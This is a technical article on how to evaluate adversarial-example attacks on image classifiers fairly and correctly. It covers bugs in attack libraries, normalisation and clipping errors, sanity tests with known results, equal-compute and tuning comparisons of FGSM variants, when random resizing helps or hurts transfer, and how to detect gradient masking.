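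DEEPSEC's code is still online. In August 2024, the *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects showed 15 open issues and no changes since 21 May 2019. Anyone who uses the platform now should assume the faults remain until they have checked.

Bugs in evaluation code can also make a defence look strong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, whose designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Fixing one line of their evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The designers then added a new component to the defence, but it contained another bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that there are often thousands of ways to make a fixed attack fail by subtly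 breaking it. A programmer can easily do this by accident.

### The same attack in different libraries

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that public code libraries often contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. It advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

The main libraries' FGSM code is fairly reliable. AttackBench tested the versions in Torchattacks, Foolbox, DeepRobust, CleverHans and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit and found similar results. The large differences between libraries were in iterative attacks, which have more settings for a programmer to choose.

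The clearest case is APGD. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ limit, the AdvLib version had an optimality score of 97%, while the original code had 39.1%. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. An optimality score is not a success rate, so a score of 39.1% does not necessarily mean that the original code failed on 61% of the images.

The default loss is the most obvious possible cause of the performance gap. The original code uses cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the difference between the true class's score and the best other score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Cinà and colleagues noted that the losses differ but did not test whether this caused the gap. On CIFAR-10, the same two versions of APGD performed about equally well, with a top score of 97.5%, so if the loss is responsible, its effect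 must depend heavily on the models or the data. Running both versions on ImageNet with the same loss would show whether it is responsible.

The cause is clearer for ART's version of APGD. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all the pixel changes, it scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. AttackBench's search for the smallest successful ε allows about 1,000 gradient calls in total, or 100 for each of ten trials. If each of the five starts uses 100 calls, the search ends after two trials. It then never tries the smaller values of ε, so the attack scores poorly for perturbations it had no chance to reduce.

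The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, because ART's version still found an adversarial example of some size for 98.8% of the images. The default is a bad match for this test, but it isn't a bug, since more restarts might have helped in a test at one fixed ε with no limit on computation.

Some code also runs more backward passes than it needs. Cinà and colleagues found versions of two other attacks, FAB and Carlini and Wagner's, that compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract one from the other. Subtracting the scores first gives the same result with one backward pass instead of two, because the gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients. The slower version therefore completes fewer steps in the same number of passes.

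Other faults stopped attacks completely:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless its starting images all fool the model.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's version of the FMN attack can crash when it limits the number of changed pixels.

A script that catches an error and moves on to the next batch can be worse than one that crashes, because the results cover only the batches that worked and the user may not notice. The number of output images should always match the number of input images.

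### One name for several algorithms

Two correct programs can also disagree because they run different algorithms under the same name. For the translation-invariant attack, TI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues smooth the gradient. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues shift the input image instead. Torchattacks' *TIFGSM* smooths the gradient, but by default it also resizes the image at random, so it combines TI and DI.

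Smoothing and shifting can even move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +3, −1 and +3. Smoothing with equal weights gives the middle pixel a gradient of (3 − 1 + 3) / 3, or about +1.7, so the attack increases its value. If the model were exactly translation-invariant, shifting the input and mapping the gradient back would return the original −1, so the attack would decrease it. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the results of one version may not apply to the other.

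In Torchattacks, *DIFGSM* and *TIFGSM* both randomly resize the image by default, so comparing them shows at most what smoothing adds to resizing. If most of *TIFGSM*'s success comes from resizing, an experimenter who concludes that smoothing helps more than resizing would be crediting TI with the effect of DI.

PI-FGSM is the name of two unrelated methods, so a table that lists only "PI-FGSM" could refer to either. In the patch-wise iterative attack, each step is larger than usual, and any part of a pixel's change that exceeds ε spreads to the pixels around it. The pre-gradient iterative attack computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the previous gradient. It is similar to NI-FGSM, which uses a point ahead in the direction of the running sum of gradients.

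Two names can also refer to the same attack, as BIM and I-FGSM do. A paper should therefore give the update formula, the library and its version, and every setting, including unchanged defaults.

### Adding the perturbation after normalisation

Normalisation turns each colour value x into z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation for that colour. An attack that adds ε to z instead of x therefore changes x by only σε. The fourth column of the table gives this change for ε = 8/255. The last column shows the effect of also clipping the attack's output to the range from 0 to 1, which is correct for x but not for z.

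| Colour | μ | σ | Actual change, in levels out of 255 | Levels that remain after clipping z to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | 1.83 | 124 to 182 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | 1.79 | 116 to 173 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | 1.80 | 104 to 161 |

The two errors have opposite effects. If the clipping error is absent, the attack runs at about 1.8/255 and is weaker than labeled. An iterative attack's step size shrinks by the same factor, so the output looks like that of a normal attack with a small ε. The clipping error can make the attack look very strong. It raises a dark red value of 40 to 124, for example, and removes all the image's shadows and highlights, so the model may misclassify the image even if the attack itself contributes nothing.

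Setting ε to 0 exposes the clipping error, because the attack should then return the input unchanged. A Torchattacks user opened an issue, listed on Ecosyste.ms, titled "torchattacks.FGSM(model, eps=0) perturbs image". Passing normalised images to an attack that expects values from 0 to 1 would cause this, although other errors could too.

Making the normalisation the model's first layer avoids both errors. Someone who has to attack normalised images can divide ε by σ for each colour. For ε = 8/255, this gives 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue. The clipping range must also change, to −2.12 to 2.25 for red.

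If the data loader still normalises the images, wrapping the model in this way normalises them twice. A white pixel's red value then reaches the network as 7.70 instead of 2.25. The model's accuracy on clean images will usually fall sharply, so the experimenter should measure it through the same code that runs the attack.

These errors distort a comparison most when they affect only one side of it. Some libraries accept the mean and standard deviation as settings and handle the conversion. If an experimenter sets them for one library and forgets them for another, the first attack runs at 8/255 and the second at 1.8/255, under the same label.

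### Tests with a known result

A few dozen images are enough for most of the following tests. The tests should use a model without a defence, because a defence can make a correct attack fail.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Set ε = 0 and turn off random starts | The output is identical to the input, and accuracy equals clean accuracy | Wrong clipping range, or hidden resizing or rounding |
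| Measure the largest change to any pixel value | ε for FGSM; no more than ε for iterative attacks | About 0.22ε suggests the normalisation error; more than ε suggests missing clipping |
| Find the lowest and highest pixel values | Both are between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 255) | Missing clipping |
| Score one image alone and in a batch, before and after the attack | The scores are the same each time, apart from rounding | The model is in training mode |
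| Take one very small FGSM step | The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes | Wrong sign, label or loss |
| Replace the gradient's signs with random signs | The average loss rises much less than under FGSM | The gradient doesn't reach the pixels correctly |
| Run FGSM from two libraries on the same images | Almost every pixel value is the same | Different preprocessing, loss or labels |
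| Run an iterative white-box attack with ε = 0.5 | Close to 100% success | A bug, or too few or too small steps |

**Evaluation mode.** PyTorch models have a training mode and an evaluation mode. In training mode, a ResNet's batch normalisation layers rescale their inputs with the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. Each forward pass also updates the stored averages that the model uses in evaluation mode, so an attack can alter the model even though the weights stay the same. Some networks contain dropout layers, which switch off random units in training mode and make FGSM's results vary from run to run.

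Attacking an image alone and then in a batch, and comparing the results, is also a good test for MI-FGSM. A program that normalises gradients over the whole batch instead of per image will pass most of the other tests, but its result for each image will depend on the other images in the batch.

For a very small step, the loss should rise by about the amount that FGSM's linear approximation predicts. In a network made of linear pieces, such as a ResNet with fixed batch normalisation, it rises by *at least* that amount as long as the step stays within one piece, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores and so never falls below its tangent. If the loss rises by clearly less than predicted, either the step crossed into another piece, rounding errors obscured the result or the code is wrong. Repeating the test with a smaller step and 64-bit numbers helps to tell these apart.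 If the loss falls by about the predicted amount, the code almost certainly has the wrong sign, perhaps because someone left it in targeted mode.

A linear model provides an exact test. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, where a positive score means the correct class. When all three inputs are 0.5, the score is 0.75. With ε = 0.1, FGSM must return 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the score to 0.4. The drop of 0.35 equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Code that omits the sign function changes the three inputs by different amounts.

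Correct FGSM implementations from two libraries can still disagree at pixels whose gradient is almost zero, because a rounding error can reverse the sign. These pixels should be few and have little effect on the predictions. In iterative attacks, small differences can grow from one step to the next, so it is best to compare the images pixel by pixel after the first step and compare which images fool the model after the last. Agreement between the libraries is good evidence that the code is correct, but not proof, since programmers sometimes copy code, including its mistakes, from one library to another.

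One check is to run the attack with a very large ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The model then gives them all the same prediction, which is wrong for 99.9% of images if the 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common. An attack that uses gradients should do at least this well. Cinà and colleagues run a similar check by recording each attack's success with no limit on ε. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the better versions of APGD reached 100%, but Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack reached only 42.9%, a clear sign that something had gone wrong. The test is fair only if the steps are large enough to reach ε. Ten steps of 1.6/255 can move a pixel by only 16/255, even if ε allows 127/255.

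Most FGSM variants become a simpler attack when the experimenter switches off the new part, so another test is to check that the variant's code then produces the same image as the simpler attack's code.

| Attack | Setting that switches off the new part | Attack that should give the same image |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | One step of size ε | FGSM |
| PGD | No random start | I-FGSM |
| MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM | μ = 0 | I-FGSM |
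| VMI-FGSM | β = 0 | MI-FGSM |
| DI | p = 0 | The attack it builds on |
| TI with a smoothing kernel | A 1×1 kernel | The attack it builds on |
| SI | Only the unscaled copy | The attack it builds on |
| Admix | η = 0 | SI |

These tests also reveal hidden extra components. If Torchattacks' *TIFGSM* still differs from I-FGSM with a 1×1 kernel, the random resizing is probably still on. The tests can't show that a variant's new component works. Checking that takes a small calculation by hand, such as following one pixel through three steps of MI-FGSM.

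### Why FGSM can do worse at a larger ε

When a good iterative attack succeeds less often at larger values of ε, the cause is usually a bug. An attacker with a larger limit can still use any change that a smaller limit allows, so raising ε should never lower the success rate. Carlini makes this argument about a DEEPSEC table in which an attacker on MNIST succeeded less often with an ε of 0.6 than with 0.2.

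But FGSM doesn't use this freedom. It moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so a larger ε means a longer step in the same direction. Carlini's draft attributes the strange result in DEEPSEC to this property of single-step attacks.

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, and the model errs when it is negative. Along the FGSM direction from an image, the margin might start at 2 and fall by 1 for each 1/255 added to ε, reaching −2 at ε = 4/255. If the gradient then changes so that the margin rises at the same rate, it returns to 2 at ε = 8/255. FGSM would then fool the model at 4/255 but not at 8/255. I-FGSM with a limit of 8/255 would recompute the gradient after passing the lowest point, turn back and stay close to that point.

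When ε reaches the full pixel range, clipping sets every pixel with a non-zero gradient to either 0 or 1, so little remains of the original picture except its influence on the signs. The model will usually misclassify the result, but this is not guaranteed. In AttackBench, FGSM found an adversarial example for 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the search had no limit on ε and could double it until it exceeded the full range. Some of the failures may have come from a tested model that obscures its gradients.

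An experimenter can separate this effect from a bug by running FGSM at several values of ε up to the limit and counting an image as fooled if any of them works. The success rate then cannot fall as the limit grows. The gradient at the original image is the same for every ε, so testing ten values takes only one gradient call and ten more forward passes.

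## Giving each attack the same compute and the same tuning

Even with correct code, a comparison can be unfair if one attack gets more computation than another, or if one is carefully tuned while the other runs with its default settings. A common safeguard is to give every attack the same number of iterations. Wang and colleagues do this in TransferAttack, where untargeted iterative attacks take ten steps, but the amount of computation per step varies widely. The table gives average success on their 12 victim models, excluding the surrogate, on the assumption that each attack used its published number of copies or samples.

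| Attack on ResNet-50, ten steps | Gradient calls | Average success on 12 victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 33.1% |
| DI | 10 | 45.6% |
| SI | 50 | 43.5% |
| Admix | 150 | 53.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 48.8% |

DI beats SI with a fifth of the gradient calls and comes within about three points of VMI-FGSM with a twenty-first of them.

Wang and colleagues report that several newer attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, do worse than the older VMI-FGSM, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. But these two attacks change only the step size, the momentum and the sign function, so they need about one gradient call per step, while VMI-FGSM needs 21. It is fairer to compare them with MI-FGSM, which scores 33.1%. AI-FGTM still scores lower (31.0%), but AdaMSI-FGM scores slightly higher (34.9%).

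### Gradient calls, running time or convergence

Giving each attack the same number of gradient calls is the easiest rule to reproduce, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. AttackBench's limit on passes works this way. The rule favours attacks that do a lot of work outside the gradient, such as STM, which runs a separate network to restyle each image. It also favours attacks like GGS, whose samples must be computed one after another, because it doesn't count the extra time this takes.

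Equal running time includes this overhead and is closer to the limit an attacker faces, but it also favors attacks with efficient code and a convenient batch size. Niu and colleagues timed nine attacks and could run ANDA, one of the newer ones, on only one image at a time, while most of the others processed 64 together on ResNet-50. They also found NI-FGSM slightly faster than MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 (47.6 images per second against 43.5) but clearly slower on Inception-v3 (41.7 against 52.6), although the two attacks do almost the same work. Small differences in speed are therefore weak evidence that one attack needs less computation than another.

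For most of the attacks they timed, the two rules nearly agree. MI-FGSM processed 43.5 images per second on ResNet-50 and VMI-FGSM 4.7, a ratio of about 9, although VMI-FGSM makes 21 times as many gradient calls. Both speeds fit the formula

time per image = 13.5 ms + 0.95 ms × gradient calls

where the fixed 13.5 ms makes up more than half of MI-FGSM's time. The formula predicts 4.9 images per second for GGS, with its 200 calls, which is exactly the measured speed. It predicts the same for PGN, another attack with ten steps and 20 samples per step, but PGN managed only 2.5. PGN also estimates how the gradient changes around each sample, which takes a second gradient, and with 400 calls the formula gives 2.5. A table that listed only steps and samples would hide this factor of two. In this case the hidden cost doesn't change the ranking, since GGS had the higher success rate with half the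 calls.

The third option is to run each attack until it stops improving. This suits a white-box test of a model's robustness, where the tester wants the strongest result and cares less about compute. It favours slow attacks that keep finding new adversarial examples after faster ones have stopped.

In a transfer test, the rule is hard even to define. The surrogate's loss can keep rising while success on the victims falls, so waiting for that loss to level off may stop the attack far too late. Stopping when the victim's error rate levels off would use information that a transfer attacker doesn't have. A long run also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Niu and colleagues' tests, RAP, which looks for the worst nearby change at every step, ran for 400 steps and took about 19 times as long as VMI-FGSM. Its average success on the eight other models was 46.1%, while VMI-FGSM's was 48.1%.

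If there is enough compute, the best solution is to plot each attack's success rate against the number of gradient calls, using several values such as 10, 50, 200 and 1,000. Readers can then see how the attacks rank at the number of calls they care about.

### VT, IR and TAIG against plain averaging

An attack that averages many gradients should at least beat the simplest attack that averages the same number. Li and colleagues tested this in TA-Bench for three methods whose inventors had credited their success to something more specific:

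- Variance tuning (VT), the method inside VMI-FGSM, corrects each gradient with gradients from noisy copies of the image.
- IR adds a penalty that discourages parts of the perturbation from depending on one another, and estimates it by randomly removing patches of the perturbation.
- TAIG replaces the gradient with an integrated gradient, an average over a series of scaled copies of the image.

Li and colleagues built a baseline for each method by keeping its change to the input and discarding its theory. VT's baseline added uniform noise to the image, computed several gradients, averaged them and took a step. IR's baseline did the same with randomly dropped patches, and TAIG's combined scaling with noise. Each baseline used as many backward passes per step as its corresponding method. For VT, that was 20 passes per step, or 2,000 per image over 100 steps.

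Averaged over the ten surrogates, all three baselines lowered the victims' accuracy more than the methods they imitated. The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. They conclude that most of the benefit may come from changing the inputs and averaging the gradients, not from the mechanisms the inventors proposed.

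This is plausible for VT because it adds the difference between two single gradients to its neighbourhood average, which puts back some of the noise that the averaging removed. The baseline uses only the average.

The test refutes the claim that these mechanisms explain the whole gain, at least in TA-Bench's conditions. It doesn't refute the original finding that VMI-FGSM transfers better than MI-FGSM, or show that sampling neighbours is useless, since the baselines sample neighbours too. Li and colleagues kept the three methods' original settings, which their inventors had chosen for other conditions. VT's inventors used ten steps at ε = 16/255 and noise of up to 1.5ε, while TA-Bench used 100 steps at ε = 8/255 and has a standard noise range of ε. Tuning VT for TA-Bench's conditions might close the gap.

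### What MI-FGSM could do with 210 gradient calls

VMI-FGSM uses 210 gradient calls. To test whether its update rule justifies that much compute, an experimenter should give MI-FGSM the same number of calls. The result will depend on how the experimenter allocates them.

The simplest way to match compute is to run MI-FGSM for 210 steps instead of ten. At ε = 16/255 and α = ε/T, each step would move a pixel by only 0.076 levels. With the usual 1.6 levels, the steps could total 336 levels, although the pixel must stay within a range 32 levels wide. Neither step size is likely to help transfer much. In TransferAttack, MI-FGSM already fools its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.9% of images after ten steps, so the other 200 would mostly make the surrogate more confident in its mistakes. With μ = 1, each new gradient would also make up a smaller share of the running sum, and the last would contribute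 under 0.5% of the total weight. Extra steps may also overfit to the surrogate, since I-FGSM's ten steps transfer worse than FGSM's single step. Momentum may delay this overfitting, so it's still worth running the 210 steps to check.

MI-FGSM could instead take ten steps and average 21 gradients from random neighbours at each step. Niu and colleagues ran a nearly identical attack, with 20 neighbours, as a baseline for GGS. The table gives average success on eight models other than the ResNet-50 surrogate.

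| Attack | Gradient calls | Average success on eight victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 28.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 48.1% |
| MI-FGSM with plain averaging | 200 | 63.7% |
| GGS | 200 | 79.9% |

Plain averaging beats VMI-FGSM by 15.6 points with slightly fewer gradient calls. This supports TA-Bench's result under conditions much closer to those VMI-FGSM was designed for (ten steps, momentum and ε = 16/255). Part of the gap may come from plain averaging's wider noise, which went up to 2ε, compared with 1.5ε for VMI-FGSM. Three of the eight victim models had adversarial training, and wider noise tends to help against such models. Noise range doesn't explain GGS's lead over plain averaging, because both attacks used the same range.

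A third option is to run MI-FGSM for ten steps from each of 21 random starting points. A transfer attacker would then have to choose one of the 21 resulting images without querying the victim model, and the image with the highest loss on the surrogate may just be the most overfitted to that model. Counting an image as fooled if any of its 21 versions works would give MI-FGSM 21 attempts to VMI-FGSM's one.

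### Step size, iterations and momentum

Small changes to the step size can matter more than a new update rule. GI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with a few large steps at the start to build up the running sum. Niu and colleagues used five such steps with a search factor of ten. GI-FGSM averaged 36.0% on the eight victims, compared with 28.6% for MI-FGSM and 31.1% for NI-FGSM, so the large early steps gained about three times as much as NI-FGSM's look-ahead. The early steps also use extra gradient calls, and an equal-compute test would give MI-FGSM the same number of extra calls.

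A slightly larger step can also remove part of the advantage that a step size of exactly ε/T gives MI-FGSM. If a pixel's gradient reverses once near the beginning of ten steps at ε = 16/255, I-FGSM moves the pixel only 12.8 levels with steps of 1.6, but the full 16 with steps of 2.

TA-Bench's results suggest that much of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM under the ℓ∞ limit comes from using more of ε, which makes a longer change, rather than from finding a better direction. On a ResNet-50 surrogate under that limit, I-FGSM fooled the victims 12.2% of the time and MI-FGSM 17.6%. When Li and colleagues limited Euclidean length instead, the rates were 12.1% and 12.8%, and momentum made no difference over all ten surrogates. Momentum may still help attacks such as DI, which use a different random copy of the image at each step.

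Rankings of sampling attacks also depend on the number of samples per step. Niu and colleagues varied this number for VMI-FGSM, GGS, PGN and a related attack, GRA. All four improved considerably up to about 15 samples. GGS, PGN and GRA kept improving beyond that, so using more samples favours them over VMI-FGSM.

### Tuning without favouring one attack

An experimenter who tunes one attack and leaves the other at its defaults is partly measuring the value of tuning. They can avoid this by writing down which settings to tune and which values to try for each attack, then giving each attack the same number of trials.

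The tuning trials need different images from the final test. If 20 settings all have a true success rate of 40%, each rate measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would look about 4 points better than it really is, and the best of five about 2.5 points better. The overestimate is smaller when all the settings run on the same images, but the winner still benefits from luck. Li and colleagues avoided this bias by tuning on 500 images that did not overlap with their 5,000 test images.

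Testing on new images removes the part of the score that came from luck in choosing a setting, but extra trials still give an attack an advantage, because 20 trials are more likely than five to include a setting that really is better. Equal trials can also mean unequal computation. Twenty trials on 500 images take 100,000 gradient calls for MI-FGSM and 2.1 million for VMI-FGSM. With the same compute for tuning, MI-FGSM would get more trials, so a paper should report both the number of trials and the total number of gradient calls.

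Attacks need to be retuned when the base attack changes. Several attacks in TA-Bench disturb a chosen layer inside the surrogate, and Li and colleagues searched for the best layer for each model. On ResNet-50, the best choice for FIA and NAA was position 2 with plain I-FGSM but position 4 with a stronger base that combined several input changes. Reusing position 2 with the stronger base would have weakened both attacks.

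Tuning can also leak information about the victim models. If an experimenter chooses the setting that works best against Swin and then reports success against Swin, the attack is no longer a blind transfer attack, even on new images. Niu and colleagues chose GGS's sampling radius by comparing success rates on the same nine models that appear in their main results, and settled on 2ε as a compromise between ordinary and adversarially trained victims. VMI-FGSM kept its published radius. GGS's 16-point lead over plain averaging is probably too large for this tuning to explain, but plain averaging had to use the radius chosen for GGS.

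Li and colleagues also tuned attacks on the models they used in their main test, but when they repeated the test on 15 new victims, the best combination changed. On the original victims, SE, an attack designed for vision transformers, lowered average accuracy to 18.6% using one surrogate. LinBP, which changes how gradients flow back through the network, lowered it to 18.8% using another. On the new victims, LinBP lowered accuracy to 30.8% and SE to only 36.4%. The new victims probably suited LinBP better. Tuning on the original victims can't explain the reversal, because it would have favored LinBP on those victims, since LinBP was tuned on them while SE kept its published settings.

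A smaller gain on new victims doesn't prove a leak either. FIA's advantage over I-FGSM on ResNet-50 shrank from 19.3 to 15.9 points. RFA's advantage shrank more, from 40.3 to 26.0 points, even though Li and colleagues had simply downloaded its surrogate, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To measure the leak, an experimenter would need to tune an attack twice, once with the test victims and once without them, and compare the results on the same victims.

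### When random resizing helps and when it hurts

A setting that helps an attack with one surrogate can hurt it with another. In *The Scissors Effect* (June 2026), Jiang and Chen studied the random resizing and padding in DI. They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 16/255, and varied the probability p of transforming the image at each step. The victims were Inception-v3, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

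With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success rose from 44.0% without DI to 58.6% with DI at every step. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. The rise and the fall each occurred on all four victims. These rates include images that the victims already misclassified. On correctly classified images alone, both changes were larger, with a gain of 18.0 points and a loss of 12.1. The adversarially trained model was still the better surrogate with DI.

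Jiang and Chen tested how much adversarial training is needed by using six ResNet-50 models, each trained with a different ε, to attack Swin-B on 500 images.

| Training ε of the surrogate | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
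| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

A training ε of 0.5/255 was enough to make DI harmful. The turning point was less clear against a ViT-B victim, where DI had almost no effect at 0.5/255 and 1/255 but was clearly harmful from 2/255 upwards.

On adversarially trained surrogates, the harm from DI came mainly from resizing. When Jiang and Chen tested DI's two parts separately, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points and shifting the image lowered it by 2.3. Both parts helped on ordinary surrogates. Jiang and Chen's main tests shrank the images, while Xie and colleagues' original DI enlarges them, but a version that enlarged them did even more harm (14.2 points, against 9.1 for shrinking).

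Their explanation is that resizing shifts the gradient on every model, but averaging over resized copies helps only when the gradient is noisy. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at copies altered by up to 1/255 per pixel. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. Averaging over 20 resized copies reduced the gradient's variance to 6% of that of a single unresized gradient on the ordinary model, but raised it to 138% on the adversarially trained model. Resizing shifted the gradient by about the same relative amount on both.

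This explains the results for most of their models, but not all. On the surrogate trained at 8/255, averaging reduced the variance to 3%, so DI should have helped, yet it lowered success by 6.6 points. The effect also depends on the data, as it was only a few points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it never exceeded 1.5 points at the standard resizing rate.

TA-Bench's results fit the ImageNet pattern. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing I-FGSM with a combination of input changes, including DI, cut the victims' average accuracy from 87.8% to 35.7%. With RFA's adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell only from 47.5% to 43.0%. These results don't isolate DI's effect, but the combination clearly helps much less with the adversarially trained surrogate.

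Jiang and Chen proposed a rule that switches DI off when the cosine similarity is above 0.92. With the threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect on all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to be certain. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven. Over all 27 cases it was right 21 times, as often as checking whether the surrogate had undergone adversarial training. That check is enough when the model's training is known. Otherwise, it is safer to test the attack with and without DI on validation images and separate victim models.

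### The case for default settings

Tuning takes time, and readers have to trust that the experimenter put equal effort into every attack. Using default settings throughout saves that time and prevents the experimenter from quietly improving a favourite. Most users also run the defaults, so testing them shows which attack works best for someone who installs a library and calls a function, which a tuned comparison doesn't.

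But an attack can have several sets of defaults. Jiang and Chen report that MI-FGSM, computed on the same adversarially trained ResNet-50, fooled Swin-B 68.6% of the time with Torchattacks and 42.2% with TransferAttack. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the rates were 40.9% and 23.9%. They note that the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and preprocessing. An experimenter who took MI-FGSM from one library and a rival attack from the other could create a gap of 26 points using only default settings.

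The measured benefit of DI varied just as much. For attacks transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin-B, Jiang and Chen found a gain of 13.2 points with Torchattacks but only 0.2 with TransferAttack. Wang and colleagues' own TransferAttack results show a gain of 17.2 points for what should be nearly the same comparison. The library alone can't explain Jiang and Chen's 0.2-point gain, so some other setting probably differed.

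Default settings are tuned too, since the inventors chose them, often on the same few models that later papers use as victims. They may also suit only one kind of surrogate. DI's usual setting is p = 0.5. In Jiang and Chen's tests, on images that the four victims classified correctly, this setting raised average success from 31.2% to 45.3% with the ordinary ResNet-50 but lowered it from 70.5% to 65.9% with the adversarially trained one. With the adversarially trained surrogate, DI would therefore rank below plain MI-FGSM at default settings but tie with it if tuning allowed p = 0. Both results are correct, and a careful paper reports both.

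## Detecting gradient masking

In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within ε, but the gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy to lead even a correct and well-tuned attack to them. The model then looks more robust than it is, and the comparison can rank the attacks in the wrong order. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. Masking can also arise by accident during training, or because floating-point arithmetic rounds small numbers.

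### How gradients become useless

Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and FGSM returns the original image. A change of 8 levels can still push most pixels to a neighbouring multiple and alter the prediction. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which avoids the zero gradient by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

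Ordinary networks have a milder form of this problem. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and passes no gradient back for them, and max pooling passes gradient back only to the largest value in each window. A perturbation can change which values get through. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that FGSM at ε = 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units in a small CIFAR-10 network. Using smooth substitutes in the backward pass usually changed accuracy by about one percentage point, but it cut accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69% on one network trained on photographs of house numbers.

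Randomness in a defence makes each gradient unreliable. The random resizing and padding used in DI began as a defence for ImageNet classifiers, and its designers' strongest attack left an Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. That attack used a few random patterns fixed in advance and overfitted to them. *Obfuscated Gradients* instead averaged the gradient over new random draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at about ε = 8/255. It counted an attack as successful only if the model made the intended error all ten times it was tested.

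Gradients can also vanish in very deep computations. If each of 50 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. Defences that clean an image by passing it repeatedly through another network are prone to this. FGSM still works with small gradients because it uses only their signs, but it fails once they round to zero or rounding errors change their signs.

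### A loss that rounds to zero

Rounding can cause trouble even in a network with no defence. Consider a classifier with two classes, and let m be the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. The cross-entropy loss is

L = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

At m = 2 the loss is 0.127. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no predictions, so the same adversarial examples exist, but m rises to 20 and the loss falls to about 0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer rounds 1 + e⁻²⁰ to 1 and gets a loss of exactly zero.

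The gradient can then have the wrong sign. For one pixel, the gradient is

p_wrong · s_wrong + (p_true − 1) · s_true

where p is a class's probability and s is the rate at which its score rises with the pixel value. Suppose that s_wrong = 1 and s_true = 3. The exact gradient is 2 × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 3), or −4 × 10⁻⁹, so FGSM should darken the pixel. But the computer rounds p_true to 1, which eliminates the second term and leaves +2 × 10⁻⁹. FGSM brightens the pixel instead, which helps the true class. Once m exceeds about 104, the other term also rounds to zero and FGSM does nothing. In pure 16-bit arithmetic, that happens when m is only a little over 17.

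The attacker can avoid this by dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the loss, or by lowering the loss for the second most likely class instead of raising it for the true one. In the example, the loss for the wrong class is 20 and its gradient is about 3 − 1 = 2, so the attack correctly darkens the pixel.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that targeting the second most likely class usually worked best. They tested this on a 50-layer WideResNet trained on downsampled ImageNet images. At ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 19.78% to 3.36% under FGSM and from 2.02% to 0.40% under PGD. Part of FGSM's improvement comes from a second attempt, because they tried the new loss on the images where the old one had failed and counted a success with either loss. For PGD, they compensated by giving the original attack extra random starts.

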